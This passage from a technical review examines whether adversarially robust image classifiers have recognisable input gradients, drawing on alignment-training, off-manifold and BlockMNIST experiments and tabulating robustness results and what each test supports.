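- *Nearest neighbour:* towards the most similar photograph in a sample from class t.
- *Diffusion model:* the density gradient for class t minus the density gradient for photographs in general, both as estimated by a diffusion model.

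By Bayes' rule, the subtraction in the diffusion version removes the part that all classes share. These are the results for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 under AutoAttack:

| Training | Unaltered images | L2 of 0.5 | L-infinity of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned, one image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned, class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned, nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
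| Aligned, diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

All four versions gained substantial robustness. Raising λ made the attacked images look more like their targets and the networks more robust. Ganz and colleagues call the diffusion version comparable to adversarial training. That is fair for L2, where it trails by about 5 points, but at 8/255 it trails the network trained for that budget by almost 14. At an L2 budget of 1.0, which none of the networks had trained for, the diffusion version reached 30.43% accuracy, compared with 18.81% and 25.26% for the two adversarially trained networks.

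Adding alignment to existing methods also helped. For a larger network trained with TRADES, it raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.54% to 45.78% and improved accuracy on unaltered images.

The experiment shows that the alignment term causes robustness. Whether the *recognisable appearance* does is less clear. For the one-image and class-mean versions, the required direction is r(t) − x, where r(t) is a fixed picture for class t. That is exactly the gradient of the score

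z(t) = −½ ‖x − r(t)‖²,

which rates an image by its distance from the fixed picture. When one such score is subtracted from another, the ‖x‖² terms cancel and the difference is linear in x. So the training term pushes the network towards simple template matching, with weights as smooth as the template pictures. That might produce robustness regardless of whether anyone recognises the pictures. A useful control would align the gradients with equally smooth patterns that don't resemble the classes.

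The diffusion version may be circular. Ganz and colleagues rule out copying gradients from a robust network because the robustness might be copied too. But a diffusion model learns from noisy photographs, and Kaur and colleagues also trained their smoothed network on noisy photographs. The other three versions avoid this problem, and they gained less robustness.

The vision transformer results fit the claim in the paper's title least well. With the three simpler kinds of target, Ganz and colleagues judged the model's gradients to be better aligned than after standard training, but its robust accuracy was 14% to 15% in L2 and at most 0.21% in L-infinity at 8/255. With diffusion targets, the figures were 61.02% and 22.1%. A model can therefore have visibly aligned gradients and almost no robustness at the standard L-infinity budget.

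This training shapes the gradient at ordinary photographs, where gradient attacks begin, so it could make those attacks fail without making the network robust. AutoAttack includes a search that uses no gradients, so the measured robustness is unlikely to be entirely illusory. An attack designed for this defence would be a stronger check.

### Robustness off the data manifold

Ganz and colleagues' smallest experiment suggests why alignment and robustness might go together. They placed two classes of points in alternating clusters along a straight line in a plane. An attack could move each point by 15 units, which wasn't enough to carry it along the line into the other class. After standard training, accuracy under attack was still 0.0%, because the decision boundary ran so close to the line that a small sideways step crossed it. With nearest-neighbour alignment, accuracy under attack was 75.5%.

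Srinivas and colleagues apply the same idea to photographs. Realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of all pixel combinations, and they picture this part as a thin curved surface, called the data manifold. From a given photograph, some directions run along the surface towards other plausible images, and the rest lead off it.

Split the gradient of a network's output into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it. For very small random noise u, the output changes by about u·∇f, so the expected squared change is proportional to ‖∇f‖². If the noise points only off the surface, only the off-surface part counts. Hence

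(squared change from off-surface noise) / (squared change from all noise) = ‖∇f off the surface‖² / ‖∇f‖².

The left side measures the network's relative sensitivity off the manifold, and the right side measures how far its gradient departs from the manifold. If the gradient's component along the manifold has length 3 and its component off the manifold has length 4, the ratio is 4²/(3² + 4²), or 64%. If training shrinks the off-manifold component to 1, the ratio falls to 10%, and a picture of the gradient shows mostly changes that lead to other plausible images.

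This equality is close to a restatement, and it doesn't explain why training should shrink one part and not the other. Common robust training methods treat both parts the same way, and Srinivas and colleagues argue that the difference comes from the training data. All the training photographs lie on the surface, so the network needs its sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart. It can lose sensitivity off the surface without losing accuracy, so a penalty on the whole gradient reduces the off-surface part first.

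To test this on CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18s with gradient penalties, randomised smoothing or L2 adversarial training, each at many strengths and with ten random starts. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, supplied an estimate of the surface directions. For alignment they compared each network's gradient with a diffusion model's density gradient, using a similarity measure based on a third network's internal responses. The same pattern appeared with all three methods:

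| Strength of robust training | Sensitivity off the surface | Sensitivity along the surface | Accuracy | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Higher than along it | High | High | Low |
| Intermediate | Low | Still high | High | Highest |
| Excessive | Low | Low | Falls steeply | Falls |

Alignment therefore peaks at an intermediate strength. This fits the results for the extreme TRADES network, whose predictions never changed and which produced meaningless pictures. A comparison of moderately robust networks can thus show recognisability rising with robustness, even though the trend reverses at higher robustness.

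Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training produces this pattern, and that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for an ideal classifier's gradients. The similarity measure is also a stand-in for human viewers.

### Keeping some pixels and retraining

A gradient can look sensible without pointing to the pixels that contain the evidence. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the common assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more. Their method works like this:

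1. Train a network and compute the gradient of its predicted class's score for every image.
2. Rank the image's values by the size of their gradients.
3. Keep the top k% of values in every training and test image, and set the rest to zero.
4. Train a new network on these images and measure its accuracy.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the bottom k%, and subtract the second accuracy from the first.

Retraining is necessary because the original network was never trained on images full of zeros and might fail on them for that reason alone. As an invented example, if the retrained networks reached 50% accuracy with the top tenth of the values and 60% with the bottom tenth, the result would be −10 points. The ranking would then be worse than a random one, which gives zero on average.

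For a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the difference was negative whenever k was below 40%, so the values with the *smallest* gradients were more useful for learning the classes. For adversarially trained networks, the difference was positive and grew with the budget used in training. Shah and colleagues ranked the values by score gradients, which a shift in the scores could distort, but they report that cross-entropy gradients give the same result.

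The measurement shows what a new network can learn from the remaining values, which may not be what the original network used. The pattern of zeros might itself contain information about the class. The measurement also covers only the location of large gradients, not the pattern of lighter and darker values in a perturbation.

### BlockMNIST, where the answer is known

With real photographs, nobody knows for certain which pixels a network relies on. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which this is known. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square with diagonal lines and is the same for both classes.

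Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the square changed almost none of their answers, so they were classifying by the digit alone. The standard networks' gradients still highlighted both the digit and the square, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the digit's changing position caused the effect, and tested this by always placing the digit at the top. The standard networks' gradients then highlighted only the digit. They call the original effect feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images.

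A simpler version shows how this happens. Each input has ten values. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and all the others are 0. A network could classify these inputs by adding up the first five values. Its gradient would then be the same for all five, although four of them are 0 and contribute nothing to the answer. Shah and colleagues prove that the loss gradient of a very wide network with one hidden layer can be equal across these five values after standard training. In their experiment, standard networks behaved this way, while the gradients of networks trained against L-infinity changes of 0.35 highlighted only the value that gave the class.

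Shah and colleagues leave open how adversarial training suppresses leakage. One possibility is that it makes the network ignore small values. An attacker who can change every value by 0.35 can lower the sum for a +1 input from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which reverses the answer. Suppose that before adding, the network instead sets any value between −0.35 and 0.35 to zero and moves every other value 0.35 closer to zero. The attacked signal of 0.65 then contributes 0.30, the other four values contribute nothing, and the answer stays correct. This network's gradient is zero wherever there is no signal.

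The leaked gradient does show that a digit in the other block would affect the answer. Likewise, a perturbation that changes the background of a photograph can show that features placed there would affect the network's output, without showing that the network used the background to classify that photograph.

### Newer tests and tools

In another 2026 test on CLIP-type networks, Yang and Zhou compared their 20-step attack with two standard 100-step attacks. The 100-step PGD attack raised the attacked network's own target score to as much as 0.63, compared with 0.49 for the 20-step attack, but the independent judge found no more evidence of the target.

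Some recent methods are designed to produce recognisable pictures for standard networks. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) look for a meaningful change to an image that would give it a different label. They point out that an adversarial attack can have the same objective, and that how the size of a change is measured determines whether the search produces a meaningful change or an adversarial one. Their method measures size with the internal features of a *robust* network, searches only among the outputs of an image generator, and starts with a path to a real example of the target class.

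The classifier under study helps determine where the path ends, but the generator, the robust network and the real example could all supply recognisable structure. Zaher and colleagues used datasets other than CIFAR-10. A good check on any such method is to run it on two classifiers known to rely on different features. If the pictures look the same, they can't show what either classifier uses.

### Correlation, cause or neither

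These tests support different kinds of conclusion, depending on what the researchers changed.

| Test | What changed | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues | The method of making a network robust | Correlation between robustness and recognisable pictures |
| Ganz and colleagues | The direction of the gradients in training | Cause: the alignment term produces robustness, though perhaps not through the pictures' appearance |
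| Srinivas and colleagues | The strength of robust training | Correlation between alignment and robustness off the manifold, up to a peak |
| Srinivas and Fleuret, score shift | All class scores, by the same amount | Neither: a picture from one score needn't reflect the classification |
| Srinivas and Fleuret, CIFAR-100 | How well the density gradients match real photographs | Cause: this changes the pictures while accuracy changes little |
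| Shah and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | The pixels available to a new network | Correlation between large gradients and useful pixels, but only for robust networks |
| Shah and colleagues, BlockMNIST | The position of the digit | Cause: a varying position makes standard gradients mark unused regions |
| Yang and Zhou | The attacked network, the attack and its budget | Correlation between target score and independent evidence, only within robust networks |
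| Zaher and colleagues | The measure of distance | Neither, without a comparison between classifiers |

Blanking the square in BlockMNIST is the most direct check of what a network uses, because it shows whether the same network changes its prediction when part of the image is removed. A comparable test for a CIFAR-10 perturbation would start with a feature that people recognise in the perturbation, such as a ship's mast. Researchers would remove masts from photographs of ships, make equally large edits elsewhere as a control, and measure how often the network still classifies the images as ships.
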